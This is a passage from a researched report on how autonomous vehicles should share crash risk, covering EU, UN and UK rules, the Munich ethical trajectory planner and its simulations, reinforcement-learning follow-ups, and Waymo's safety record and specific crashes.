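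The EU regulation adds that the car's strategy should take account of how vulnerable road users are. This is compatible with the ban on using personal characteristics if it means giving pedestrians and cyclists more protection because they have no metal shell around them, but not if it means estimating each person's fragility. Suppose a car must hit one of two pedestrians, a 30-year-old with a 10% chance of being killed or an 80-year-old with a 40% chance. A car that minimised expected deaths would hit the 30-year-old. It would be using age only to predict injury, but it would still be choosing between people by a personal characteristic. Its choice would also go against the preference of most Moral Machine players, who wanted to spare younger people over older ones.

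Checking compliance may be difficult. According to the European Commission, a manufacturer has to document how its system works in emergencies and declare that the system poses no unreasonable safety risk. But the template for this document has no separate entry for unavoidable harm. The definition of unreasonable risk compares the overall risk with that of manually driven vehicles, so a system could pass that test while shifting risk from one group to another.

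*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended these rules in March 2026 without changing the clauses on dilemmas. It mainly concerns self-parking cars, which manufacturers will be able to sell in unlimited numbers. Other fully automated vehicles remain limited to 1,500 registrations per type each year. A self-parking car may not exceed 30 km/h and must avoid every collision with anyone or anything in its path. Excluding reaction time, a car braking hard, at 8 metres per second squared, stops in about four metres from 30 km/h and about twelve from 50 km/h. Regulators can therefore require self-parking cars to avoid the dilemma altogether, but the same requirement would be much harder to meet on a fast road.

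### The UN and British rules

In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems, in two versions. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve vehicles before sale under a 1958 agreement, and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is for members of a 1998 agreement, including the United States and China. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reports that automated systems must drive at least as well as a competent human.

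Neither version appears to contain a rule on dilemmas. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley Austin, quotes the draft's requirement that when a collision is unavoidable, the system "shall aim to mitigate its severity". This could mean braking to reduce the force of an impact, but it does not determine who should suffer the impact. *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), by the US road safety regulator NHTSA, summarises the draft's main provisions. Neither account mentions personal characteristics, the ranking of passengers and pedestrians, or the number of people at risk.

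The omission fits the rest of the framework, which relies more on a "safety case" than on fixed tests. A safety case is a manufacturer's structured argument that its system is free of unreasonable risk, and the manufacturer could explain its crash rule in it. But Sidley notes that the draft set no quantitative performance requirements, so two companies could choose different crash rules and both make an acceptable case.

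The rules are not yet in force everywhere. Countries have six months to object to Regulation No. 185 under a notice dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026). Unless more than a fifth of them do, it will take effect around the end of January 2027. UN News had expected this to take about a month. Members of the 1998 agreement each decide whether to incorporate their version, and Sidley thinks the United States almost certainly won't. The US regulator is instead updating its own voluntary guidance. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, lists possible topics for the update, and dilemmas are not among them.

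Negotiators have discussed who counts as a road user. In May 2026 an expert from Sentient Futures proposed including animals in the definition, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). Others asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects, and the experts postponed the question. Including animals would require cars to take more care around them, but would not by itself give a dog's life the same weight as a person's.

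Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 has no rule on dilemmas either. It requires the government to publish a statement of safety principles, but the statement does not have to cover unavoidable crashes. The principles must aim to make AVs at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers and to make the roads safer overall. Both aims concern the level of safety rather than how it is shared among road users. If human drivers would kill 100 car occupants and 100 pedestrians, and AVs would kill 10 occupants and 60 pedestrians, the roads would be much safer even if the cars had systematically favoured their passengers.

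### Age and public opinion

German and EU law forbid software to act on the preference for sparing the young over the elderly, one of the strongest in the Moral Machine data. Whether governments should keep the ban depends partly on what the public really wants and how much weight those wishes should carry.

One argument for overriding the public is that constitutional rights exist to protect people from majorities. The players who favoured the young also favoured people of higher status. Anyone who wants the law to follow only the first preference needs a reason for the distinction, which the survey cannot provide. Legislators and experts can be required to give reasons, which courts and critics can examine. The commission's reasons were confused about numbers, but readers could see the confusion because the commission published them.

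The ban also contradicts public opinion less than the Moral Machine results suggest. When Bigman and Gray offered equal treatment as an option, most people chose it, even for age, although more concrete options drew less support. Legislators who are unsure what the public wants have good reason to choose the rule that does not rank citizens. A rule based on age would also be hard to apply, because a car would have to estimate age from height, build or movement in half a second and might mistake a short adult for a child.

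Supporters of considering age can use the commission's own reasoning against the ban. If a rule may be justified because it serves everyone before the victims are known, priority for the young could be justified the same way, since everyone who grows up under it benefits from it while young, as the "fair innings" argument holds. The ban also has a drawback if years of life matter. If a car had to hit either a ten-year-old with 70 years left to live or a seventy-year-old with 15 in each of 100 crashes, 4,250 years of life would be lost if cars ignored age and hit each half the time, but 1,500 if they always spared the child. Since 100 people would die either way, the ban amounts to a decision to count lives rather than years of life.

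Another objection is about who made the decision. A minister chose the 14 members of the commission, two of whom worked for carmakers. But the German parliament passed the act, which gives the ban a democratic basis in Germany. That basis is weaker in the rest of the EU, because the European Commission adopted the dilemma clauses in a technical regulation after consulting a committee on motor vehicles. Elected legislators had delegated this power to it but did not vote on the clauses. The idea that dignity forbids comparing lives is also stronger in German law than in much of Europe. In 2020, an expert group advising the European Commission had recommended that the public help work out how cars should handle dilemmas.

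On balance the ban seems justified, mainly because public support for an age rule is so uncertain once people have an alternative. The case for leaving the number of lives saved unregulated is much weaker, because saving more lives has the broadest support in the surveys and does not require software to judge what kind of person anyone is. If legislators think dignity forbids choosing by numbers, they could say so in the law, as the commission did in its guidelines.

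The law can also protect children without ranking them above anyone else. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a 2026 proposal to clarify in the UN rules that children, like animals, cannot be expected to respond predictably to vehicle signals or traffic rules. Manufacturers would have to allow for this in their safety cases. A car that slows down near a school because a child might run into the road also makes the street safer for everyone else.

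## A driving planner that shares out risk by formula

German and EU law give programmers no figures for weighing a small risk to one road user against a larger risk to another. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), of the Technical University of Munich (TUM), propose a formula for this in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, published in Nature Machine Intelligence in 2023. Their software, a research prototype, shares out risk in ordinary driving as well as in emergencies. In ordinary driving, a small change of position shifts risk from one road user to another. Shariff calls this the "statistical trolley problem", and a crash dilemma is an extreme case of it.

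### From many paths to one

A trajectory is a path together with the speed at each point along it. The planner chooses one in four steps, which it repeats ten times a second:

1. It generates many possible trajectories, with different speeds and sideways positions, and estimates the risk that each would create for every road user nearby.
2. It sorts the trajectories into four levels of validity.
3. It calculates a cost for each trajectory in the highest level that contains any.
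4. It selects the trajectory with the lowest cost, which the car follows until the next round.

In a doctoral thesis on the planner, *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, Geisslinger (2024) found that planning two seconds ahead was enough. Longer horizons took more computing time without significant improvement.

A neural network uses a map and up to two seconds of each road user's past movement to predict where they will go. For each future moment, it gives a most likely position and a bell-shaped spread around it. The planner calculates how much of that spread overlaps the space the AV would occupy, which gives the probability of a collision. It multiplies this probability by the expected harm to get the risk at that moment. The planner uses the highest risk at any moment as the risk of the whole trajectory, because adding up the moments would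 count the same near miss many times.

These probabilities cover only uncertainty about where other people will go. They leave out sensor errors, so a pedestrian the sensors miss does not enter the calculation.

### How the planner estimates harm

Harm runs from 0, when nobody is hurt, to 1, the greatest possible harm. The estimate starts from how abruptly a collision would change each party's speed. If road users A and B have masses m and speeds v, and α is the angle between their directions of travel, the change for A is

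Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α).

The square root is the relative speed of the two parties, and the fraction gives the lighter one the larger change in speed. Suppose a 1,500 kg car travelling at 15 metres per second hits a cyclist from behind. The cyclist is travelling at 5 metres per second and weighs 100 kg including the bicycle. Their relative speed is 10 metres per second, so the cyclist's speed changes by about 9.4 metres per second and the car's by about 0.6.

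An S-shaped curve turns this change into harm:

H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_area)).

The researchers fitted the constants to US crash records so that H is the probability of an injury rated level three ("serious") or higher on a standard medical scale. The value of c_area depends on which part of a vehicle is hit. Pedestrians and cyclists have their own constants because the same change in speed hurts them more than it hurts people inside a vehicle.

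The model ignores property damage and, as German law requires, age and gender. In the crash data, hits on the driver's side appeared worse than the same hits on the other side only because the passenger seat is more often empty. The researchers removed this bias by making the two sides equal.

The planner's developers deliberately avoided saying whether death is always worse than a lifelong disability. Their scale scores faster crashes higher, so it reflects the danger of death indirectly, but it has no separate value for a life. This fits awkwardly with the priority the German act gives to human life, and it leaves open when a likely injury should outweigh a tiny risk of death.

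### The maximum acceptable risk

The lowest level of validity contains trajectories that the car physically cannot follow. Above it are those that would lead to a collision, then those that exceed a maximum acceptable risk, and finally the valid ones. If at least one trajectory is valid, the planner considers travel time and comfort as well as risk. Otherwise it considers only risk.

The threshold limits how much risk the car can take to go faster. Geisslinger simulated an AV stuck behind a slow scooter on a country road with oncoming trucks. The car accepted more risk the further it fell below its target speed, so without a threshold it overtook the scooter. With a maximum acceptable risk of one in ten million, it stayed behind.

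Speed limits already set such a threshold implicitly. Geisslinger and colleagues did not propose a value for theirs, because they thought society should debate how much risk to accept in exchange for mobility.

### The risk formula

The risk part of the cost combines four principles:

J_Risk = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − w_B J_R

Each w is a weight, and each J measures how badly a trajectory does on one principle:

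- J_B is the average risk across all road users. In a given scene, the trajectory with the lowest average also has the lowest total, so this is the utilitarian term. The B stands for Bayes, after a name for this principle in the ethics of risk.
- J_E is the average difference in risk between each pair of road users. It is zero if everyone bears the same risk.
- J_M is the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely. The planner raises it to a power γ, which brings it closer in size to the other terms.
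- J_R adds up the risks to people who are responsible for the danger, each multiplied by a degree of responsibility r between 0 and 1. The planner subtracts it, so their risk counts for less.

The example below leaves out the last two terms. One passenger and one cyclist are at risk, and the car can follow trajectory A or B.

| | Trajectory A | Trajectory B |
|---|---|---|
| Risk to the passenger | 0.01 | 0.03 |
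| Risk to the cyclist | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Average risk, J_B | 0.030 | 0.035 |
| Difference in risk, J_E | 0.040 | 0.010 |
| J_B + J_E | 0.070 | 0.045 |

If only total risk counts, the car follows A. If equality counts as much as total risk, it follows B, although B adds 0.02 to the passenger's risk and removes only 0.01 from the cyclist's. The two trajectories tie when equality has one sixth of the weight of total risk. Someone equally likely to be the passenger or the cyclist would do better under A, so the case for B has to rest on fairness to the cyclist.

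Because J_B and J_E are averages, adding road users who face no risk can lower both. Suppose a trajectory puts a risk of 0.04 on a pedestrian and none on anyone else. With one other road user in the scene, J_B is 0.02 and J_E is 0.04. With nine others, they fall to 0.004 and 0.008. The pedestrian is in just as much danger, but these two terms now count for a fifth as much against the time the car would lose by slowing down. The worst-off term and the maximum acceptable risk do not shrink.

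The formula also counts road users rather than individual people. The car cannot detect how many people are inside another vehicle, so a full minibus counts as much as a lone driver.

### Reducing the protection of people at fault

The responsibility term depends on three things, the first of which is whether someone has broken the traffic rules. The planner maps the area that each road user could legally reach in the next few moments. A cyclist, for example, is responsible for avoiding a collision that would happen outside the cyclist's area. Second, drivers of motor vehicles carry a small responsibility at all times, because heavy vehicles cause most of the danger on the road. Third, a driver is more responsible if they could have avoided the collision, as when they run into the vehicle in front.

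Geisslinger and colleagues argue that this is fair and that it discourages people from stepping out in front of AVs on the assumption that the cars will stop. They admit that software cannot tell a careless pedestrian from one who is running for their life. This strengthens Harris's objection to machines that punish people, since the car might protect someone less who has done nothing wrong.

The 2022 paper limits r to less than 1 so that the car always takes a responsible person's risk into account. But this limit isn't enough, because J_B divides each risk by the number of road users and J_R in that version does not. With two road users and r = 0.6, a responsible pedestrian's risk adds half its value to the cost and then subtracts 0.6 of it. If only these two terms counted, putting the pedestrian in more danger would lower the cost. In his thesis, Geisslinger warns of this and prevents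 it by dividing J_R by the number of road users too.

### Results in 2,000 simulated scenarios

The researchers compared three versions of the planner in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios from cities, country roads and motorways. The ethical version used the formula without the responsibility term. A selfish version minimised only the AV's own risk, and a standard version ignored risk. The 2022 paper weighted the principles equally. In the later thesis, Geisslinger repeated the test with weights from a survey (53% for total risk, 12% for equality and 35% for the worst-off) and also tested each principle alone. The table shows the total harm across all the simulated crashes, and lower is better.

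| Planner | AV | Pedestrians and cyclists | Other vehicles | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical | 9.48 | 1.50 | 4.23 | 15.21 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 3.41 | 3.16 | 15.54 |
| Standard | 12.30 | 7.75 | 8.63 | 28.68 |
| Total risk only | 9.32 | 1.58 | 4.00 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 0.89 | 4.61 | 20.24 |
| Worst-off only | 16.26 | 5.10 | 6.55 | 27.91 |

Compared with the selfish planner, the ethical one reduced harm to pedestrians and cyclists by 56%, but increased harm to the AV by about 6% and to people in other vehicles by about a third. Total harm fell by only 2%, so the formula mostly shifted harm away from unprotected road users, as intended.

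Most of this benefit came from counting other people's risk at all. The planner that considered only total risk protected pedestrians and cyclists almost as well as the full formula and caused slightly less harm overall. Adding a maximum acceptable risk of one in 100,000 to the ethical planner cut total harm from 15.21 to 12.00, about ten times the improvement from replacing the selfish planner with the ethical one. A stricter maximum of one in a million cut it only to 12.73. Geisslinger suspects that driving more cautiously can cause crashes in the simulation because the other vehicles never react.

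The other road users followed fixed paths, so they would run into an AV that had stopped. This affects all the results, and it is also why the researchers could not test the responsibility term. Many of the scenarios were deliberately difficult, and the winning planners in a 2023 competition on the same platform solved only 36% to 50% of the problems set. The amounts of harm therefore do not predict what would happen on real roads, and there were too few crashes to conclude much from small differences.

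The German ethics commission says that programming to minimise victims must reduce everyone's risk equally. Geisslinger considers that the planner meets this condition, but it did not reduce harm equally. Compared with the standard planner, the ethical planner reduced harm by 81% for pedestrians and cyclists, 51% for other vehicles and 23% for the AV.

Anyone can repeat the test with TUMFTM's *EthicalTrajectoryPlanning*, the public code for the planner. Running one version through all the scenarios takes about 48 hours with a graphics processor. TUM (2023) announced road tests with its research vehicle, EDGAR, as the next step.

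### Principles out of context

Kirchmair and Paulo criticised the planner in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms* (2023), published in the same journal as the planner. According to a summary in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026), they objected that the planner takes some ethical principles out of context and that the principles can directly oppose each other.

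The worst-off term is probably the clearest example of a principle used outside its original context. Geisslinger and colleagues trace it to the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that a society should arrange its basic institutions to benefit its least advantaged members. Rawls was writing about people's prospects over a whole life, and thought a maximin rule made most sense when nobody could estimate the probabilities. The planner estimates them but leaves them out of this term. In the simulation, a planner using only this term caused more harm to pedestrians and cyclists than the selfish planner did.

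Geisslinger agrees that the principles conflict. The thesis gives three invented choices between two options, each affecting two people. In each case, option 1 is better under one principle and option 2 is better under the other two.

| Option 1 | Option 2 | Prefers option 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of harm 1.0 for one person, none for the other | 50% chance of harm 0.6 for each | Total risk |
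| Certain harm of 1.0 for both | 10% chance of harm 0.1 for one person, none for the other | Equality |
| Certain harm of 0.6 for one person and 0.5 for the other | 50% chance of harm 1.0 for each | Worst-off |

The second case is the most striking, because a planner that followed equality alone would choose the greatest possible harm to both people over a small chance of a minor injury to one. Geisslinger gives such cases as the reason to combine principles, which the European Commission's expert group had recommended in 2020. In the thesis, submitted a few months after the criticism appeared, Geisslinger also defends the planner as engineering, arguing that philosophers look for consistent, final theories while engineers try to improve on what exists. Geisslinger presents the planner as a first suggestion that should start a discussion.

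This answers the objection about conflict well, since any rule that considers more than one thing will face conflicts, and a weighted sum always settles them. It answers the objection about context less well, because adding a misapplied principle to two others does not correct it. Choosing the weights also requires a great deal of moral judgment, so it matters who chooses them.

### Who should set the weights?

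Geisslinger and colleagues did not fix the weights. They wanted a "social consensus" among all road users, but also suggested that countries, cultures or even individuals might choose their own. Individual choice would bring back the social dilemma. In the worked example, the passenger's risk is 0.01 if the car ignores equality and 0.03 if it gives equality equal weight, so a self-interested owner would set equality's weight to zero, and the cyclist would have no say in the choice.

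Geisslinger ran an online survey to find out what the public might want. Each of its nine questions offered a choice between two ways of distributing risk between two unnamed people. In one question, option A gave the first person an 80% chance of a harm of 0.6 and left the second unharmed. Option B gave the first a 70% chance of a harm of 0.4 and the second a 20% chance of a harm of 1.0. Total risk is the same in both. Someone who cares most about equality should choose B, and someone who cares most about avoiding the worst possible outcome should choose A.

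A computer then found the weights that best fitted each person's answers, and the averages for 247 people became the survey weights used in the simulations above. For 81% of participants, at least one combination of weights fitted every answer, compared with about 7% expected if people had answered at random. So the three principles describe most people's choices in these questions quite well.

The averages are much less reliable as a measure of what society wants. About 80% of the participants were men, most were German, and the largest age group was 20 to 30. They had found the survey through LinkedIn or the journal article. They also disagreed widely, especially about the worst-off, and Geisslinger acknowledges that an average of their views is a compromise rather than a consensus. The thesis suggests that a later survey could ask people which settings they would accept.

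Engineers also make choices that the survey did not cover. One is the power γ in the worst-off term. The survey used the plain harm, in effect setting γ to 1, while the planner uses a γ chosen to scale the term down. A harm of 0.5 stays at 0.5 when γ is 1 but shrinks to about 0.001 when γ is 10, so a weight of 35% in the survey may not have the same effect in the car. Engineers also decide how much weight to give speed compared with safety, which Geisslinger set by experiment. Cyclists might care more about that choice than about the balance between equality and total risk.

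*A Framework for Human-Reason-Aligned Trajectory Evaluation in Automated Vehicles* (2025) considers the priorities of policymakers and society as a whole, along with those of drivers, cyclists and pedestrians, and notes that these groups may rank safety, legality and efficiency differently. The planner's critics also want the public involved. In *Enter Technico*, Hölzer (2025) reviews a book by Paulo and Kirchmair, whose subtitle includes "Why Your Opinion Matters" and who say that the people have to decide whom cars should save.

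Different decision-makers should probably choose the different settings. A regulator could set the maximum acceptable risk and the trade-off between risk and speed, as governments already do with speed limits, and answer to voters for the result. Surveys could inform how much weight each principle gets. Judging by the simulation results, a mistake in those weights would do less damage than a poorly chosen maximum risk, unless it made one principle dominate the others.

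### Learning to drive with the formula

Later researchers have used the Munich formula to train a car's software instead of having the car calculate it for every trajectory. *Learning to Drive Ethically* (Li and Okhrin, 2025) used reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. The program, EthicAR, earned rewards for making progress and reaching its destination, and lost points for collisions. It also had to keep a separate ethical cost, calculated with the Munich formula without the responsibility term, below a limit.

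Dangerous moments are rare in ordinary traffic, so the program at first had little to learn from. Li and Okhrin made it revisit the experiences it had predicted least accurately, including those with unexpected ethical costs. They trained it on 1,300 traffic scenarios recorded in US cities by the robotaxi company Waymo, then tested it on 75 new ones. The table compares the average risks at the strictest of three cost limits with those of a standard version that had no risk cost.

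| Training goal | Risk to the AV | Risk to others |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical | 0.029 | 0.071 |
| Selfish | 0.041 | 0.099 |
| Standard | 0.082 | 0.398 |

There is only weak evidence that training the planner to protect others also makes its own passengers safer. The ethical version was safer for the AV than the selfish one, but at the loosest limit the selfish version had the lower risk to the AV, 0.025 against 0.031, and the results varied a great deal between scenarios. The ethical version's advantage over the standard version is much clearer. In one scenario, EthicAR stayed behind a cyclist on a two-lane road with heavy oncoming traffic, while the standard version tried to overtake and left very little room.

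This approach is less transparent than the Munich planner. An engineer can look up the cost of every trajectory that the Munich planner rejected, but a trained network only outputs a target speed and position. The limit in this approach applies to the expected cost over a whole drive, so a program can meet it on average and still occasionally take a high risk. The Munich planner's maximum acceptable risk applies to each manoeuvre and rules out any that exceeds it whenever a safer one is available.

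### Risk from the other person's position

Tolksdorf and colleagues object that the Munich planner estimates risk only from the AV's point of view. An AV overtaking a slower car may know its own path exactly, but the other driver may not have seen it in the blind spot and could react badly when it cuts in. This point about uncertainty is a good one. They are mistaken, though, that the planner overlooks differences in how badly a collision would hurt each party, because its harm model takes account of mass and protection.

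Their own planner estimates two risks for each possible collision, one from the AV's position and one from the other road user's. Its egoistic setting minimises the first risk, its altruistic setting the second, and its collective setting the average of the two. The planner has no separate terms for equality or the worst-off, so its collective setting is closest to the total-risk part of the Munich formula.

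They tested the settings in 683 simulated scenarios of turning at a junction, merging and driving on a US highway. Compared with the egoistic setting, the collective one increased the AV's risk by 7.5% to 8.7% and reduced the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3%. These percentages have different baselines, so they aren't enough to show that the exchange was worthwhile. But overall risk, measured separately, was no higher under the collective setting than under the egoistic one in any comparison.

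The altruistic setting gave the worst overall result. It put the AV at considerable risk without consistently making others much safer than the collective setting did. This is a practical argument against requiring cars always to sacrifice their passengers, and it holds whether or not anyone would buy such a car.

The collective setting also changed how the car drove. At a junction where the egoistic car turned left ahead of an approaching vehicle, the collective car waited. When merging, it took a narrow gap if the other drivers could easily predict its movements, and a wider one further back if they could not. A car that accounts for other people's uncertainty therefore need not always be slower.

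The researchers had to set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand to low, moderate or high, because models of how people predict an AV's movements are still at an early stage. As in the Munich tests, the other vehicles did not react to the AV. Nobody knows yet whether the same exchange of risk would hold among drivers who brake, swerve or learn to take advantage of a car that makes allowances for them.

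## Robotaxis in service and whether crash dilemmas arise

Unlike the simulated planners described above, robotaxis already drive millions of miles a week among people who react to them.

### Where driverless taxis operate

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, is the leading robotaxi operator in the United States. It opened to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September 2026, bringing its total to 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). By October, it operated in 15 metropolitan areas and planned to expand to ten other countries, according to *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026). It has roughly 4,000 cars and reportedly wants 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). Its competitors include Zoox in the United States and Baidu in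 China.

In California alone, Waymo's cars completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in September 2026, about 51,000 a day. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) also reports that nearly half the miles carried no passenger. An empty car never has to choose between its passengers and a pedestrian, and it could steer into a wall and damage only property. Waymo does not appear to have said publicly whether its cars drive differently when they are empty.

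Herger's list of countries includes Germany, France, Spain and the Netherlands, where EU approval rules forbid designing a car to put its occupants' safety first. Waymo faces no such federal rule in the United States.

### The safety record

Waymo publishes its crash figures and compares them with those of human drivers in the same areas. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, including more than 90 million in the first half of that year. The table compares the number of injury crashes they had with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance.

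| Type of crash | Human drivers (expected) | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at a junction | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |
| Front of one vehicle into the rear of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| All types, including others | about 1,020 | about 180 | −82% |

Waymo's cars had about three crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, 95% fewer than the 58 expected of human drivers. The human figures come from police records. Waymo adjusts them for where its cars drive most in each city, and raises the injury figures because about 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police.

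A peer-reviewed paper that Waymo (2025) summarised found similar reductions over the first 56.7 million miles, including 92% for pedestrians and 82% for cyclists. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites an analysis of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, in which bodily injury claims were 92% less frequent than for human drivers and 90% less frequent than for those driving the newest cars.

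The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund, did its own count in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), which covers about 50 million miles up to the end of 2024. IIHS read the crash reports and counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. On that measure, Waymo had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. The reduction in all counted crashes was only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers.

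Nobody can calculate such rates for the other US companies, because they do not publish their driverless mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types across all the companies that report to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. This can show which types of crash are unusually common among driverless cars, but not how safe the cars are.

The published data have two gaps concerning who bears the harm. They record the worst injury in each crash but not who suffered it. Waymo's comparison also excludes crashes in which nothing touched its car, such as one where a robotaxi swerves and two other cars collide as a result. This exclusion is fair, because police records treat human drivers the same way.

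The airbag figures show roughly how the safety benefit divides between people in the robotaxi and people in other vehicles. Crashes that set off an airbag in the Waymo car itself were 95% less common than for human drivers. Crashes in which only another vehicle's airbag opened, calculated by subtracting the first group from all airbag crashes, were less than half as common as for human drivers (0.24 per million miles against 0.55). Both groups benefited, but people in the robotaxi benefited more. This is not evidence that the software favours passengers, because the airbags in a front-to-rear crash usually open in the car behind, and Waymo has reduced this type of crash least.

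### How the cars respond in an emergency

Waymo has described how it tests emergency responses in more detail than how its cars choose them. One of its benchmarks is NIEON ("non-impaired with eyes on the conflict"), a model of a human driver who, unlike many real drivers, is sober and already looking at the danger. Kusano, Beatty and colleagues describe tests in which another road user creates a conflict and the car needs an urgent evasive manoeuvre. The tests compare the car's collisions and serious injuries with those of a reference driver. In June 2026, Waymo offered researchers the code for a newer reference model based on active inference, a theory in which an agent picks the actions it expects to bring about preferred outcomes and reduce its uncertainty (Waymo, 2026).

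Such a benchmark sets a standard for avoiding crashes but not for distributing the harm from crashes that still happen. Suppose one manoeuvre has a 4% chance of seriously injuring the passenger and another has the same chance of seriously injuring a cyclist. A test that measures only the chance of serious injury would score them equally.

Robotaxis can steer to avoid a crash as well as brake. In February 2026, a Waymo car in Austin was approaching a green light at 32 mph when a car pulled out of a queue of traffic on its left. The robotaxi steered right but the two cars still touched, and nobody reported an injury, according to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Report 30270-14096* (2026). The account mentions nobody on the right, so it does not show what the robotaxi would have done if a cyclist had been there.

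Much modern driving software is a neural network trained on recorded traffic to predict what road users will do next and what a good driver would do in response. Developers can then refine it in simulation, rewarding progress and penalising collisions. They don't need to write a rule for choosing between a cyclist and a pedestrian, so there may not be one. Real examples of such a choice are too rare to learn from, so the network's behaviour in a dilemma would depend on what it had learned in ordinary traffic and on the size of the penalties.

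Those penalties can amount to a moral rule. Suppose a developer sets a penalty of 10 for hitting a pedestrian and 4 for hitting a car, and the network must choose between a 15% risk to a pedestrian and a 30% risk to a car. The expected penalties are 1.5 and 1.2, so it learns to endanger the car. If both penalties were 10, it would learn to endanger the pedestrian. Robotaxi companies do not appear to publish such figures, or to say whether their software counts the people at risk or when it would leave its lane to save someone.

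A software recall in December 2025 gave a rare public view of two driving rules in conflict. Waymo's cars had been stopping for school buses and then driving on while the buses' red lights were still flashing. According to the recall report (NHTSA, 2025), the software calculated that the car might be blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and moved the car to clear the way. The feature that stops cars from blocking priority vehicles already existed, but the problem appeared only after an August 2025 release changed how the software predicts other people's behaviour, so engineers had changed which rule prevailed without rewriting either rule.

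Waymo reported no collisions from this fault, but the fault has been hard to correct. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked, because most of the reported incidents happened after the fix, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. If developers struggle to make a car wait for a school bus, a common and well-defined situation, they probably cannot be sure how the car would behave in a crash dilemma.

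### Three crashes in which a car was avoiding or yielding to someone

The closest case to a real trade-off is a minor crash in Phoenix in December 2025. A dog ran into the road, and a Waymo car slowed and began moving into the lane to its right to let the dog pass. The car behind ran into it, and the robotaxi's passenger was taken to hospital with minor injuries. This account, in NHTSA's *Report 30270-13372* (2025), is Waymo's own and does not establish who was at fault.

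Without braking, the robotaxi would probably have hit the dog, while braking carried a small chance that the driver behind would fail to stop. Most people would probably want it to slow down in that situation, but a rule that people always come before animals, taken literally, might forbid braking for a dog whenever another car is behind. Waymo's account does not give the distance between the cars or how hard the robotaxi braked, so it is impossible to tell whether gentler braking would have kept both the people and the dog safe.

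In a much worse crash in Tempe three months earlier, a motorcyclist hit an empty Waymo car from behind as it slowed to turn into a car park and yielded to a pedestrian crossing the entrance. The rider fell into the next lane, where a passing car struck and killed them, then drove away. The crash, as Waymo describes it in NHTSA's *Report 30270-11713* (2025), only partly fits the pattern, because the Waymo car would have slowed for the turn even if nobody had been crossing.

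The third crash involved no second person, but it is more informative about what determines the outcome. On 23 January 2026 an empty Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica after she ran out between two vehicles queuing on the other side of the road. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account by the US transport accident investigator, the car was travelling at 17 mph, braked, and stopped in its lane almost immediately after the impact. The girl had minor injuries. NHTSA (2026) opened a separate investigation covering an estimated 3,067 vehicles.

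Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) puts the speed at impact at under 6 mph and estimates that a fully attentive human would have hit the girl at about 14 mph. An impact at 14 mph has more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph, so the lower speed is a large benefit. The comparison seems to assume that the human would also have been driving at 17 mph, but some careful drivers might have gone more slowly past a line of cars outside a school.

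A slightly lower speed could have prevented the collision. Under constant braking, the square of a car's speed falls by a fixed amount over a given distance. Here the car slowed from 17 mph to about 6 mph, so the square fell by about 253 (17² − 6²), and the square root of 253 is about 15.9. A car that started braking at the same point from 15 mph would therefore have stopped before reaching the girl. This calculation ignores her own movement, but it suggests that the important decision was the choice of speed, made some seconds before anyone knew she was there.

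### Are trolley cases irrelevant?

Crashes like these support critics of the trolley analogy, such as Nyholm and Smids. Himmelreich doubts that a car able to select a victim would often need to. He argued that ethicists should instead study mundane situations, such as approaching a crossing with a limited view, which is close to what happened in Santa Monica. Many engineers similarly say that a good driver slows down early enough that the dilemma never arises.

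None of the crashes described here required the car to choose which of two people to hit. But even if Waymo's 271 million miles contained no true dilemma, the underlying rate could still be as high as one per 90 million miles, at the 95% confidence level. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, so that rate would produce about 35,000 dilemmas a year. The real number is probably much lower, but the mileage alone is not enough to establish that it is negligible.

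If a car's makers don't plan for a dilemma, the outcome will depend on side effects of their other choices, as it did with the school buses. Keeling's defence of trolley cases as idealisations doesn't depend on how often dilemmas happen. An unrealistic case can still help establish, for example, whether a passenger's safety should count for more than a stranger's, which programmers also need to decide for ordinary traffic.

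The critics seem right about where most of the harm is, since preventing 55 of 58 serious crashes matters far more than any rule for dividing the harm in the other three. A rule is still worth a little effort. A simple default that the company has tested and published would probably be enough for the rarest cases.

### The statistical trolley problem

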